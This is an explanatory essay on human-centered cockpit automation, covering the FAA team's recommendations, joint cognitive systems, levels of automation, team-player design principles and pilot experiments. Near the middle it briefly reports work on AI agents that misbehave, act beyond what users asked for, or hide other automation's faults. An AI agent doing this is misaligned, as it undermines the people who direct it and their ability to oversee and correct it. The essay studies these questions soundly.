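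Recommendation AutomationMgt-1 was that the FAA should ensure pilots learned the philosophy behind their automation, including why the manufacturer had automated a function, how the FMS computed a descent, and when envelope protection was unavailable. Pilots would also learn their airline's policy on how much automation to use and what to do when it confused them. Several airlines had recently issued such policies. This training costs less than redesigning a cockpit, but pilots who understand why there are five ways to descend still have to keep track of them all.

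In recommendation SA-5, the team asked the FAA to encourage research on better feedback from automation. The team wanted displays that show what the automation will do next and when, and that let a pilot spot something abnormal at a glance. It also wanted the automation to make clear when it was acting without a direct instruction or overriding a pilot's command. Because there was so little evidence on feedback, the team did not ask the FAA to require any particular display.

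### What the team added to Billings

The FAA team opened its discussion of design with Billings's definition of human-centered automation, and its general principles closely resemble the attributes he gave it. The team wanted designs that cause fewer errors, tolerate those that still occur, are no more complex than necessary, and let pilots see what the automation is doing. Billings had mostly described what good automation would be like, while the team also asked why an industry that broadly accepted human-centered automation kept building cockpits that confused pilots.

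The team concluded that the deficiencies reinforce one another. For example, a manufacturer may build a vertical mode that pilots find hard to understand. The airline has no time to teach it properly, so it restricts the mode's use or leaves pilots to learn it in service. If the manufacturer hears little about the trouble, it has no reason to change the mode, and it can argue that regulators approved the design before. The confusing mode then stays in the cockpit, even though everyone involved has acted fairly reasonably.

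The team concluded that the industry needed "system solutions, not just point solutions," and that treating one issue in isolation would ultimately fail. The second claim is too strong, because ground proximity warnings greatly reduced one kind of accident, as the team acknowledged, and a single change to the autopilot would very probably have prevented the Nagoya crash. But the team's argument does explain why a simple fix can take so long to reach the aircraft. Nine years passed between the first A300-600 incident like Nagoya and the order to install the autopilot change.

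The team also wrote that it was "relatively easy to get agreement that automation should be human-centered," and much harder to agree on how to achieve it. Its own recommendations illustrate the difficulty. The team asked working groups to write the design guide, revise the autopilot rule and find ways to analyze error, warning that existing methods might be inadequate. It didn't say how a designer should choose between conflicting principles, which was also the main gap in Billings's scheme.

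### Predicted barriers and early reactions

In a chapter on barriers, the FAA team predicted that people would resist its recommendations. Money and staff were short. A company might worry that lawyers would treat a safety improvement as an admission that the old design was unsafe. Organizations would protect their territory and blame one another, as they had already done in the team's meetings. Many people in the industry also thought the FAA interfered too much.

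The longest part of the chapter lists misunderstandings about human factors. Some people thought that anyone could do human factors work because everyone is human, or that an experienced pilot was automatically an expert in it. Others believed that a specialist could fix the interface after engineers had finished the system, or that more training could make up for a bad design. The team wrote that better mode labels, for example, would not solve mode confusion if the modes themselves made no sense to pilots.

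Most of these predictions are plausible, but the chapter attributes opposition largely to self-interest or ignorance. Some objections to more regulation were reasonable. Elsewhere, the team described an airline that sought approval for satellite navigation. The airline considered the FAA's conditions unjustified and too expensive and canceled the project, although there was general agreement that the equipment would have improved safety. A certification review that adds cost and delay could have the same effect on a better cockpit display.

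The FAA's administrator, David Hinson, welcomed the report. According to Learmount, Hinson said it was imperative to "find better ways for flightcrews to deal with constantly evolving cockpit technologies." That wording suggests that pilots should adapt to the technology, while the team had mostly asked for changes to the technology and the institutions around it. NASA and the FAA set up an implementation team under Abbott and Slotte to plan improvements over the next five years or more. In Europe, the JAA planned its own working group to consider the recommendations.

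In the trade press, Learmount opened his news story by calling modern cockpits "full of traps for pilots." In a longer article, he counted the manufacturers in the team's list of 24 accidents and incidents and found that 13 involved Airbus aircraft, six Boeing and three McDonnell Douglas. This count is not evidence that Airbus cockpits were more dangerous, because the team chose the cases as examples and did not relate them to the number of flights. The team found vulnerabilities in aircraft from all the manufacturers and thought the common pattern was a greater threat than any one design.

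On January 24, 1997, seven months after the report's publication, the UK government told Parliament that the Civil Aviation Authority was still considering the 51 recommendations and was leaving any new rules to the JAA (Hansard, 1997). The Authority had supplied two members of the team. The FAA had not formally responded to the recommendations either.

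## What is a joint cognitive system?

A joint cognitive system is a set of people and machines that an analyst treats as one unit and judges by how well they control a situation together. On a flight deck, the unit is the two pilots, the autopilot, the FMS and the displays. Woods developed the idea with Hollnagel in the early 1980s, and Woods and Sarter later relied on it when they blamed automation surprises on poor coordination between pilots and equipment.

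Hollnagel and Woods (1999), in *Cognitive systems engineering*, a reprint of their founding 1983 paper, contrasted their approach with older research on people and machines, which had mostly dealt with bodies and physical work. They called a system cognitive if it pursues goals and uses knowledge of the world to reach them. A pilot is a cognitive system, and so is a pilot together with an FMS. The founders used the field's name to mean engineering the pilots and the FMS together. *engineering cognitive systems* (2017) quotes Hollnagel on a common misreading of the name as systems engineering with some psychology added. Under that reading, engineers would build an FMS and a specialist would check whether pilots can use it.

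Erik Hollnagel and David Woods developed the idea in two books, *Joint Cognitive Systems: Foundations of Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2005) and *Joint Cognitive Systems: Patterns in Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2006). By then they were mainly concerned with control, which roughly means getting a situation to where you want it and keeping it there despite disturbances.

### Losing control of a descent

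Their model of control is a cycle. People act on their current understanding of the situation, their actions and any outside disturbances produce events, and those events confirm or change the understanding. Control weakens when the understanding is wrong, or when working out what to do takes longer than the situation allows. Hollnagel distinguished four degrees of control: strategic, in which people plan well ahead; tactical, in which they follow known procedures; opportunistic, in which they react to whatever stands out; and scrambled, in which their next action is close to random.

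The 737-300 crew in Sarter and Woods's survey who missed their descent fit this model well. They had planned the flight in advance, which is strategic control. Then a controller had them level off early, and because they did not update the FMS, its cruise altitude no longer matched theirs. Nothing looked wrong until the aircraft failed to descend. When they then started down themselves, which is closer to opportunistic control, the FMS's steep descent created a new problem.

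An analyst who examined the parts separately would find an FMS that worked as designed and a pilot who forgot an entry. If they examined the whole, they would also ask why nothing on the flight deck had prompted a comparison of the two altitudes before the descent point. That question is more useful to a designer. But the model does not specify where the unit ends, so the analyst has to choose, and could reasonably include the controller, whose instruction started the trouble.

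### The expert machine and its assistant

In his 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods showed what goes wrong when designers build only the machine half of the system. He imagined a computer consultant that asks the user for data and offers a solution that is usually right. The user's job is to supply the data and catch the wrong answers.

Woods doubted that the user's authority to overrule the machine was real, because a user who can only accept or reject an answer, and who will be blamed for the outcome, may end up rejecting every answer or never daring to reject one. He also pointed out that very little was known about how well people recognize another decision maker's mistakes. In one of his examples, a program laid out all of a circuit except for five wires. The engineer who had to finish it didn't know why the program had put anything where it did, and so had to rethink the problem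 from the start.

He proposed instead to judge the person and the machine together, and to require that the pair do better than either could alone. A machine that is right more often than its users can fail this test if it makes the users worse at their part of the work.

### Lists and levels

The usual way to divide work between people and machines is function allocation, in which a designer breaks the work into functions and assigns each to whichever does it better. Paul Fitts, an American psychologist, published the best-known list of their relative strengths in a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control. In his list, people are better at improvising, exercising judgment and recognizing patterns, while machines are better at responding quickly, repeating a task exactly and doing many things at once. *The ironies of human factors* notes that such lists later got the name MABA-MABA,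 for "men are better at, machines are better at."

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank replaced the choice between person and machine with a scale. Prinzel's *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (2003) reproduces a later version with ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests an action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10 it acts on its own and ignores the person. When the A320 waits for approval before descending, it is operating at level 5, or management by consent. Level 6 is a form of management by exception.

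Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added a second dimension in 2000. They divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage could have its own level of automation. A collision avoidance system, for example, detects nearby aircraft, works out which will come too close and chooses a climb or a descent, but on most airliners the pilot flies the maneuver. The first three stages are therefore highly automated and the fourth is manual.

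### The substitution argument

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that such allocation methods rest on the false assumption that a machine can take over one piece of the work and leave the rest unchanged. They wrote that automation transforms the work, and that people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. They thought designers should worry less about who does what and more about how to make people and automation "get along together."

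Woods had listed some of these changes in 1996. In Prinzel's summary, people have to set up the new equipment and keep track of more, their role shifts toward supervision, and the parts of the system become more tightly connected. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, add that automation changes the feedback people receive.

Trimming an airliner is a good example. It is slow, repetitive work, so any list would assign it to the machine. But a pilot who trims by hand can feel through the column how far the aircraft is out of balance, and loses that feel when the autopilot does the trimming. The pilot then has to watch the trim indicators and know what the autopilot will do with the stabilizer if someone pushes on the column, which the crew at Nagoya did not know. The list leaves out these tasks because they exist only once trimming is assigned to the autopilot.

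The argument shows that a list isn't enough, but someone still has to decide whether the autopilot will trim the aircraft. "How do we make them get along?" is a good question to ask when making that decision, but it doesn't replace the decision. *Function allocation in complex systems* is more practical. It treats allocation as part of designing the whole work system, and that design work should involve the people who commission and use the system as well as engineers.

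### Eighteen experiments

Supporters of levels of automation say that designers can use them and that they predict performance. *Designing automation for human use* presents its framework of types and levels as an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how much, with the effects on human performance as the main criterion. Using this criterion requires those effects to be reasonably regular.

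Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tested whether they are, in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a higher level or a later stage as more automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions once by degree of automation and once by results, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 when more automation always goes with a better result and −1 when it always goes with a worse one.

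More automation was generally associated with better performance while the automation worked (an average tau of 0.51 over 16 experiments), but with worse performance after it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34 over nine experiments). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased, though four of the 11 experiments that measured it found no effect and two found an improvement. The team called this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther.

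They also reported that the trade-off was much steeper when automation went from analyzing information to choosing the action. Across the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. This would be the most useful result for designers, since it suggests leaving the choice of action with the pilot, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a complete breakdown, and members of the same team ran both. The ranking method also used only whether a difference was statistically significant, so these figures don't measure the size of the effects.

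A further problem is that the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. David Kaber, who had run several of the original experiments, later published a critique of the levels framework, and other researchers replied. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Kaber accepted that the experiments conflicted but wanted to refine the levels, which he considered handy and the best guidance available. He also pointed out that the car industry had adopted a standard set of levels for automated driving. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the trade-off model and argued that simplifying it in some ways and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns.

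Jamieson and Skraaning thought it was time to consider dropping levels of automation altogether. They took the four experiments in the meta-analysis that had not used students and added their own, which tested licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator. The results had no consistent pattern. More automation improved the routine performance of airline pilots, made no difference to air traffic controllers, and was associated with better situation awareness among the nuclear operators. They also cited a 2013 report by an FAA and industry working group, which found that several airlines had written rigid levels of automation into their policies and then removed them. Pilots combine the autopilot, flight director, autothrottle and FMS in ways that can't be ranked on a single scale.

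The airlines' experience is a good reason not to teach pilots a ladder of levels. The five experiments are weaker evidence against the trade-off itself, because only the one with controllers measured performance after a complete breakdown. So the trade-off has some support from laboratory studies of students but has barely been tested with professionals.

### Where Billings and the joint view part

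Billings agreed with much of this. Woods and Sarter cite him when they write that people and automation have to work as a single team, and the three of them wrote a paper together on automation surprises. Like Billings, Woods wanted the human in charge, with the computer as something like a member of staff.

Billings and Woods reach that position for different reasons, though. Billings argues that pilots should have command because they are responsible for the flight. Woods judges a design by the joint performance of people and machines. His test could be used to argue that designers should keep the pilot in command only where doing so improves that performance, although Woods does not seem to have drawn that conclusion.

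Suppose a crew gets a terrain warning in cloud and has to climb as steeply as the aircraft can. Billings would advise a soft limit, which the crew could exceed if the mountain were very close. A designer who cared only about joint performance would have many crews fly the same escape in a simulator with each kind of limit, and keep the one with which crews cleared the terrain more often. If crews with the soft limit sometimes stalled, or climbed too gently for fear of stalling, that designer would choose the hard limit, and the captain would be unable to exceed it. Billings could reply that the simulator includes only emergencies someone has thought of, and that the captain needs command authority for the others. Trials could not fully answer this fair objection, but it also prevents them from counting as evidence against his view.

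In other cases, the joint view requires more than giving the pilot final authority. A pilot who can always disconnect the automation is in command, but Woods and Sarter considered a choice between fully automatic and fully manual control a poor form of cooperation. The pilot takes over while the situation is deteriorating and loses the computer's help at the same moment.

### Can anyone measure it?

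A regulator can check whether an autopilot holds an altitude within a stated tolerance, but no comparable number defines whether a joint cognitive system is in control. Test results depend on which crews take part and which situations they face. Type certification approves an aircraft design, but the joint system also includes the crew, whom the manufacturer doesn't supply. An airline can change the joint system without changing the aircraft, for example by shortening a training course. Good results can also hide problems with the automation. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue in *How to make automated systems team players* that many joint systems perform adequately only because people make up for automation that is hard to work with.

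Researchers can calculate joint performance in simple cases. Woods describes how he and Robert Sorkin modeled an automatic alarm and a person who decides whether to act on it. In their models, the pair could do better or much worse than the alarm alone, depending on how readily the alarm sounded and how busy the person was.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a hazard occurs on 100 of every 100,000 approaches. Alarm A catches 99 of them but also sounds on 5 percent of safe approaches, so only about 2 percent of its alarms are real. Alarm B catches 90 and sounds on 0.1 percent of safe approaches, so nearly half of its alarms are real. Alarm A does better in a test that leaves out the crew and counts only missed hazards. But if crews act on 60 percent of A's alarms and 95 percent of B's, they respond to about 59 hazards with A and 86 with B. A manufacturer could measure all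 of these quantities in a simulator, although crews who know they are being tested may respond more often than they would on an ordinary flight.

A whole flight deck is harder to reduce to a few quantities. Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) maps the functions people and machines perform and what each needs from the others, such as information, time or resources. An analyst then traces how a late or inaccurate result in one function affects the rest. *A socio technical analysis of functional properties* applied FRAM to the cockpit of a DC-9, an older airliner, to follow how information changes as it passes between the crew and the instruments in one phase of flight. Analysts can use the method before or after an accident. It depends heavily on their judgment and produces a map of where trouble could spread rather than a score. A regulator could use such a map to choose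 scenarios for a simulator trial, but would still have to decide how well the crews must do to pass.

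## What would make automation a team player?

Christoffersen and Woods named two properties that engineers need to build into automation from the beginning. Observability is how well people can see what the automation is doing and will do next, in relation to the situation. Directability is how well they can redirect it, easily and in time, without switching it off.

### More autonomy, more feedback

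Christoffersen and Woods argued that automation needs more feedback and coordination as it becomes more capable. An autopilot that only holds a heading has one target, so a pilot can learn nearly everything about it by checking the compass. An FMS can turn, descend and change speed for half an hour without a new instruction, so a pilot has many more ways to be wrong about what it will do. Each misunderstanding is also more serious when the automation has more authority. Woods (2025) made the same point about newer software in a set of seminar slides, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, arguing that misbehavior has larger consequences when the software is more capable.

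Putting data on a display is not enough to make automation observable, because a pilot still has to know which data to look for and work out what they mean for the next few minutes. The 737-300 crew who missed their descent could have found the mismatch in altitudes, but only if they had thought to look for it.

Christoffersen and Woods advised designers to show events, future behavior and patterns. Most cockpit displays show a state, such as the active mode. A pilot who looks away for ten seconds may see only the new mode, so a display of events would also show that the mode had changed and why. To show future behavior, a display might give a side view of the planned descent and mark where the automation will slow the aircraft or switch modes. Displays that show patterns save pilots reading and arithmetic. On an old four-engine panel, for example, a pilot could spot one needle out of line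 with the other three without reading the numbers. The FAA's 1996 team had wanted research on much the same kinds of display.

The automation's future behavior is probably the hardest to show, because it depends on what the pilots, the controller and the other computers do first. Woods has worked on "What's Next" diagrams to show it. He said in December 2025 that custom examples existed, but no tools that would work at scale.

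An off switch gives pilots authority over the automation without making it directable. Suppose a crew likes the route the FMS is flying but wants a gentler descent. If they can only disconnect the automation, they lose its help with the route and speed just to change the descent rate, probably at a busy moment. Disconnecting also doesn't necessarily undo what the automation has already done, as with the stabilizer at Nagoya. Cockpits do offer intermediate steps, such as selecting a vertical speed on the mode control panel. Directability depends on whether a suitable step exists and how quickly a busy pilot can find it.

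This gets harder when several automated systems act at once. Woods's slides summarize a 2025 study in which Rayo and colleagues reanalyzed 18 aviation incidents and accidents to trace how automation had helped or hindered the crew. They found that one automated system can hide another's misbehavior, or compensate for it until the aircraft reaches an unusual state that is harder to recover from. Crews could be unsure who or what had authority over each function, and difficulty changing the automation's setup could lead them to take control late and abruptly. The 18 events can't establish how common these problems are, but they show that some automation now monitors other automation, and the crew has to monitor both.

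### Ten challenges

Observability and directability leave out much of what people do when they work together. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) started from human teams instead. They argued that people who act jointly need an agreement to work together, mutual predictability, mutual directability and common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. Their ten challenges for machines fit fairly well under these four requirements.

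"Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player'" calls the often unspoken agreement to work together the Basic Compact. It commits people to put shared goals ahead of their own short-term ones, to repair misunderstandings and to signal when they can no longer take part. For example, a driver who breaks the usual compact of the road to rush someone to the hospital can warn other drivers by turning on the emergency flashers. Challenge 1 is for a machine to keep such a compact. An autopilot that sounds a loud tone when it disconnects meets part of this challenge. The autopilot on Aeroflot 593 did not, because only a light signaled that its roll control had disconnected. The compact also commits everyone to limiting the effort that coordination takes, which is Challenge 10. When a route has to be retyped during an approach, the pilot does all of that work.

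Challenge 2 is for the machine to have an adequate model of what people intend and whether they are having trouble. Challenge 3 is for people and machines to be predictable to each other. Human teams become predictable through long experience together, and organizations with high turnover rely on written procedures instead. Klein and colleagues found the same conflict as Billings between making automation adaptable and making it predictable. They added that the more a system adapts to its operator's working style, the more reluctant the operator may be to adapt to the system.

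Three of the challenges concern direction. Challenge 4 is directability, and the paper's main suggestion is a set of limits that people can change during operation without rewriting code. The selected altitude on a mode control panel is a simple example of such a limit, since the autopilot normally levels off there even if the FMS has planned a lower altitude. Challenge 7 is to renegotiate goals when the situation changes, and Challenge 8 is for planning software to treat every plan as tentative. Traditional planning software took in goals and produced a plan that was supposed to cover all situations.

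The remaining three help to maintain common ground: making status and intentions obvious (Challenge 5), interpreting other people's signals (Challenge 6) and managing attention (Challenge 9). The researchers had watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell from the display whether one of his staff had noticed the event, so he called to make sure. MITRE's *Quenching Thirst for Human Machine Teaming Guidance* later made common ground a theme for designers to investigate when they study how people do a job.

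Managing attention is difficult partly because trouble can build up slowly. When ice makes one wing produce less lift than the other, an autopilot can keep the wings level by correcting more and more, and the crew may notice nothing until the autopilot is near the limit of its control. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues said such alarms will typically sound too early or too late. If the alarm sounds when the autopilot is using half its roll control, gusts may set it off on a bumpy day, while steadily growing ice may take many minutes to trigger it. A human copilot would probably mention having to correct more and more well before then.

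Klein and colleagues thought no automation available in 2004, or expected soon, could enter into the Basic Compact as fully as people do. They could imagine machines joining a limited version of it, much as a young child or a novice joins a team, taking language literally and anticipating poorly.

Engineers can build a machine that displays its targets, accepts new instructions and behaves consistently, which covers Challenges 4 and 5 and half of Challenge 3. A machine can also report that it is failing, but it does not accept a shared goal as a person does, so it meets Challenge 1 only in a weaker sense. It can also negotiate goals only in a weaker sense. An FMS might show that a requested speed and arrival time conflict, but it has no stake in which one the crew gives up. Challenges 2, 6 and 9 require some understanding of people. For example, a computer can register that a pilot has not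 touched the controls for a minute, but a colleague can often tell whether the pilot is thinking or lost.

Newer software accepts much broader goals than an FMS does, which makes Challenge 7 more pressing. AI agents, for example, are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by using other software. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a Data & Society primer on these agents, describes a gap between what a user asks for and what the agent does, which arises because giving an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue it.

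### An interdependence table for a diversion

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) tried to turn ideas such as common ground into a procedure that robot designers could follow. It starts from interdependence, the relationships through which people and machines manage their reliance on each other. A dependency is hard if one party lacks something the task requires, and soft if help would only make the work faster or more reliable. Telling someone "watch your step" is a typical example of soft help. Johnson and colleagues report that, in their experience, great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft dependencies.

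Each relationship creates requirements for observability, directability and predictability. Predictability means that others can rely on one's actions when they plan their own. All three apply in both directions, so the machine also has to register what people are doing, and it may direct them, for example with a warning. Designers should provide only as much of each property as their chosen relationship needs, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

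A robot from Fong's earlier research shows how the requirements arise. It could steer around obstacles but could not reliably tell whether it could drive over one. For a person to help, they had to be able to see the obstacle, their answer had to change what the robot did, and the robot had to ask before going ahead. Fong's solution was a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

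The same reasoning works in a cockpit. Suppose thunderstorms are moving toward an airliner's destination, and the crew has a planning assistant linked to the FMS. An interdependence analysis lists the subtasks, then assesses how well the crew and the assistant could each do them and how much each could help the other. For this invented diversion, the analysis might look like this.

| Subtask | Who can do it | Who can assist | What each must see | What each must predict | What each must be able to change |
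|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the destination may close | Automation, from weather reports that may be old | Crew, using radar, the view outside and the radio | Crew: the age and source of each report. Automation: weather the crew has found | Crew: what will trigger an alert | Crew: a wrong report or a badly set alert. Automation: the crew's focus, by alerting them |
| Find the airports within reach | Automation, reliably | Crew, who may know of delays ahead | Crew: the assumed wind, route and reserve fuel. Automation: expected delays | Crew: when it will recalculate | Crew: the reserve or the expected delay |
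| Choose an airport | Crew | Automation, by comparing weather, runways and fuel | Crew: the reasons for each ranking. Automation: priorities such as a sick passenger | Crew: how soon an option will disappear. Automation: how long the crew will need | Crew: exclude an airport or add a requirement. Automation: reopen the choice with a warning |
| Get a clearance from the controller | Crew only | Automation, by drafting the request | Crew: the draft. Automation: the clearance as given | Crew: that the aircraft will keep to its old route until they confirm the new one | Crew: any part of the stored route |
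| Fly the new route | Automation, or the crew with more work | Crew, by checking the route and watching progress | Crew: the path from above and from the side. Automation: the crew's control inputs | Crew: the next turn, descent and mode change | Crew: one heading, altitude or leg without losing the rest |

Most entries describe something an engineer could build and a test pilot could check. The clearance row also gives the crew a job that exists only because of the assistant. Only the crew can talk to the controller, so if the controller gives them a different route, the assistant's plan is wrong until somebody types in the change. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a blind person's relationship with a guide dog, which provides navigation but creates a new need to control where it leads. In a busy descent, pilots might sensibly prefer no assistant to one they have to keep up to date.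 The method can reveal that extra work, but Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their paper does not directly address the burden of coordination.

A full analysis would also try other divisions of the work. For example, if the automation chose the airport and the crew only consented, the pilots would need to see the rejected options early enough to use one. The results depend on which subtasks someone thought to include and on the analyst's judgment of who can do what.

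The researchers used the method in a 2013 competition, which their team won, with a simulated humanoid robot and a remote operator. One task was to pick up a hose. They first recorded a successful sequence of movements and replayed it, but this failed repeatedly because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the operator couldn't intervene. The second version was observable, because it played the sequence one step at a time and showed each step in advance. The operator could now notice a bad grip but had only something like an off switch, which aborted the whole sequence. The third version, which worked, was also directable, because the operator could change, repeat or skip a step. During the five hose runs, half of the 50 recorded sequences ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered from all eight.

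Aviation researchers have also taken up the three requirements from *Coactive Design*. *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), a report from the SafeTeam project, refers to them by a standard abbreviation, OPD.

### What Billings already had

Much of this restates Billings. He wanted pilots to be informed and able to monitor the automation, which covers most of observability, and he wanted the automation to be predictable. His principle that each party should know the other's intent covers a good part of Challenges 2, 5 and 6. His subordinate automation, which a pilot can easily countermand, is close to directable automation. Klein and colleagues also cite Billings and Woods for the view that people and machines will always differ in their ability to coordinate, which will always make human-machine teams hard to design.

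The later work is more specific than Billings's principle that pilots must be informed. An interdependence table lists what pilots need to know in each subtask and whose limitation makes it necessary. Directability is also a stricter test than command, which an off switch would satisfy. Billings moved toward the stricter test in 1997, when he asked for the means to intervene constructively. He wanted machines to monitor pilots mainly to catch errors. Johnson and colleagues add soft interdependence, so they also look for ways a machine could help with a task that the pilot already does well.

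But the three requirements don't determine whether the pilot or the automation should prevail when they command opposite things. Billings thought the pilot should, with few exceptions. At Bilbao, an A320's stall protection limited the crew's flare. Even if the designer had shown the crew exactly what the protection was doing, the designer would still have had to decide whether they could exceed its limit. The requirements also don't determine who is responsible for the outcome, which was Billings's starting point.

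### Is a machine a teammate?

This gap is one reason critics object to the word "teammate." Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, mentions Johnson's 2014 paper by name in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and insists that computers are "not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners." He wants designers to think of computers as devices that people operate. He expects this to lead to better technology, because designers would use the distinctive features of computers, such as fast algorithms and advanced sensors. He also wants human responsibility to be clear. If an autopilot is a teammate, a manufacturer can more easily blame it for an accident, although an autopilot can't be held responsible.

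Shneiderman also rejects the scale on which more automation means less human control. He plots the two separately and usually aims for a high level of both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated but lets a surgeon make more precise incisions. He accepts full computer control for jobs that leave no time for a person to act, such as deploying an airbag.

Defenders of the word say it describes how the work fits together and gives the machine no special status. In coactive design, the designer considers the needs of both partners, whose abilities may be quite unequal. Johnson and Vera (2019) call the lack of "teaming intelligence" one of the most prominent gaps in intelligent systems, and say it can affect a system's performance, resilience and even viability. Cognitive Edge's *Automated partners*, which recounts a talk on the subject, says that automated systems can't make the commitments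 true teamwork requires. On this reading, "team player" describes a standard that current machines don't meet. The US National Academies also kept the word in a 2022 report on human-AI teaming.

Some defenders do claim more than this. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, looked forward to robots that would work "less like tools and more like teammates," so Shneiderman is criticizing a view that some researchers have held.

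The two sides are close on design, though. People can't have much control over a highly automated system unless they can see what it is doing and redirect it, so Shneiderman's goal also requires observability and directability. He treats the 737 MAX as a case of excessive automation, partly because the manual did not describe MCAS and pilots had no training in overriding it. Calling automation a tool doesn't settle who has final authority, either. Shneiderman approves of the interlock that overrides pilots who try to use reverse thrust before a sensor shows the aircraft is on the ground.

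Shneiderman has the better case about responsibility, since depending on a machine does not make the machine answerable. But calling it a tool is also a problem, because people tend to blame an accident with a tool on whoever was using it, and at Nagoya that would have understated the designers' responsibility. He also warns that the name of Tesla's "Autopilot" suggests more capability than the system has and can make drivers less vigilant. "Teammate" could have the same effect on pilots, who may expect the automation to notice and mention what a human colleague would. Designers can use the word as shorthand for a list of requirements, but it is a poor choice for a pilot's manual.

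## Do observable and directable systems work better in experiments?

To test whether pilots fly better when they can see what automation is doing and redirect it, researchers need to give similar pilots the same problem with different designs. One of the most detailed experiments of this kind involved a tool for planning a route around bad weather.

### Suggesting a route early or late

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested three versions of a flight-planning tool with 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Ten randomly assigned pilots used each version. In the sketching version, the pilot built a new route by clicking on navigation points one after another. In the constraint version, the pilot could also set the worst acceptable turbulence and rain, and the computer would find the shortest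 route within those limits. The automatic version had both features and also proposed its own route as soon as it detected a problem. All three versions showed the same weather and calculated the fuel and arrival time for any route.

Each pilot spent about an hour and a half learning the tool and then worked through the same four cases, thinking aloud. In one case, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois. The route north of the storms had tailwinds, while the route south had headwinds. Of the 20 pilots who could get a suggestion from the computer, 19 went north. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel. Three of the sketching pilots had never looked at the wind display.

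The computer's help had a drawback in another case, a flight out of Portland, Oregon. All 30 pilots went north of the storm, and 18 of the 20 with access to suggestions took the computer's route, which ran fairly close to the storm's forecast position. Six of the ten sketching pilots kept farther away. They had to choose the route one leg at a time, so they enlarged the map where an early turn would take them near the storm, and some of them wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others checked the suggested route on a map of the whole country and thought it looked fine. Both routes were reasonable, so the closer look made no difference to safety in this case.

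The researchers chose a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio because the computer's first suggestion for it was poor. The program treated the forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow together, although a western route was safer. One pilot with the sketching version chose the eastern route, as did three with the constraint version and four with the automatic version.

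The four pilots with the automatic version did not simply accept the computer's suggestion. Nine of the ten pilots in that group worked out routes on both sides of the storms, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them produced the western route, rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence near the end, and went back to the computer's suggestion. One said afterward that he preferred the western route.

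Layton and colleagues wrote that a design had induced 40 percent of pilots to select a poor plan. That claim is too strong, because one pilot in the sketching group chose the same route without any suggestion, and with groups of ten, a difference between one and four could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.30). The pilots' spoken reasoning is better evidence than these counts, since it shows how the suggestion became the plan they returned to when an alternative had a flaw.

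Making pilots do all the planning wasn't a reliable safeguard either. Two pilots who sketched their own routes made six attempts each before settling on one to San Antonio. Another went around the storms to the east, which used 24 percent more fuel than the western route required.

Pilots using the constraint and automatic versions could redirect the computer by changing the constraints, or draw any route they liked. But the screen did not show that the suggested route was good only if the forecast was exactly right. Layton and colleagues proposed having the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to compare them. They did not test this, and they warned that pilots might then not look for a better route than the ones shown.

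In the last case, on a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, a third of the pilots accepted a slightly longer route to avoid a storm's likely path. The researchers saw no objective way to say who was right, and they took this as a reason to let pilots create their own alternatives even when the computer makes suggestions.

### Describing the ice or telling the pilot what to do

Pilots usually have less time to deal with ice on the aircraft than to plan a route. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe a "smart icing system" that would detect ice and estimate its effect on the aircraft's performance and handling. An aid based on such a system could show the pilot the problem (a status display) or what to do about it (a command display).

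*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared status displays with command displays. Twenty-seven pilots, in three groups of nine, each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing with a status display, a command display or no aid. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if they had a command display or the icing condition was unfamiliar.

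A likely reason is that a pilot can compare a description with how the aircraft feels before choosing a response. A command omits the diagnosis, and in icing a wrong diagnosis can lead to the opposite of the correct response. Pilots normally recover from a stalled wing by lowering the nose, but if ice has stalled the tail, they may have to pull back and retract the flaps.

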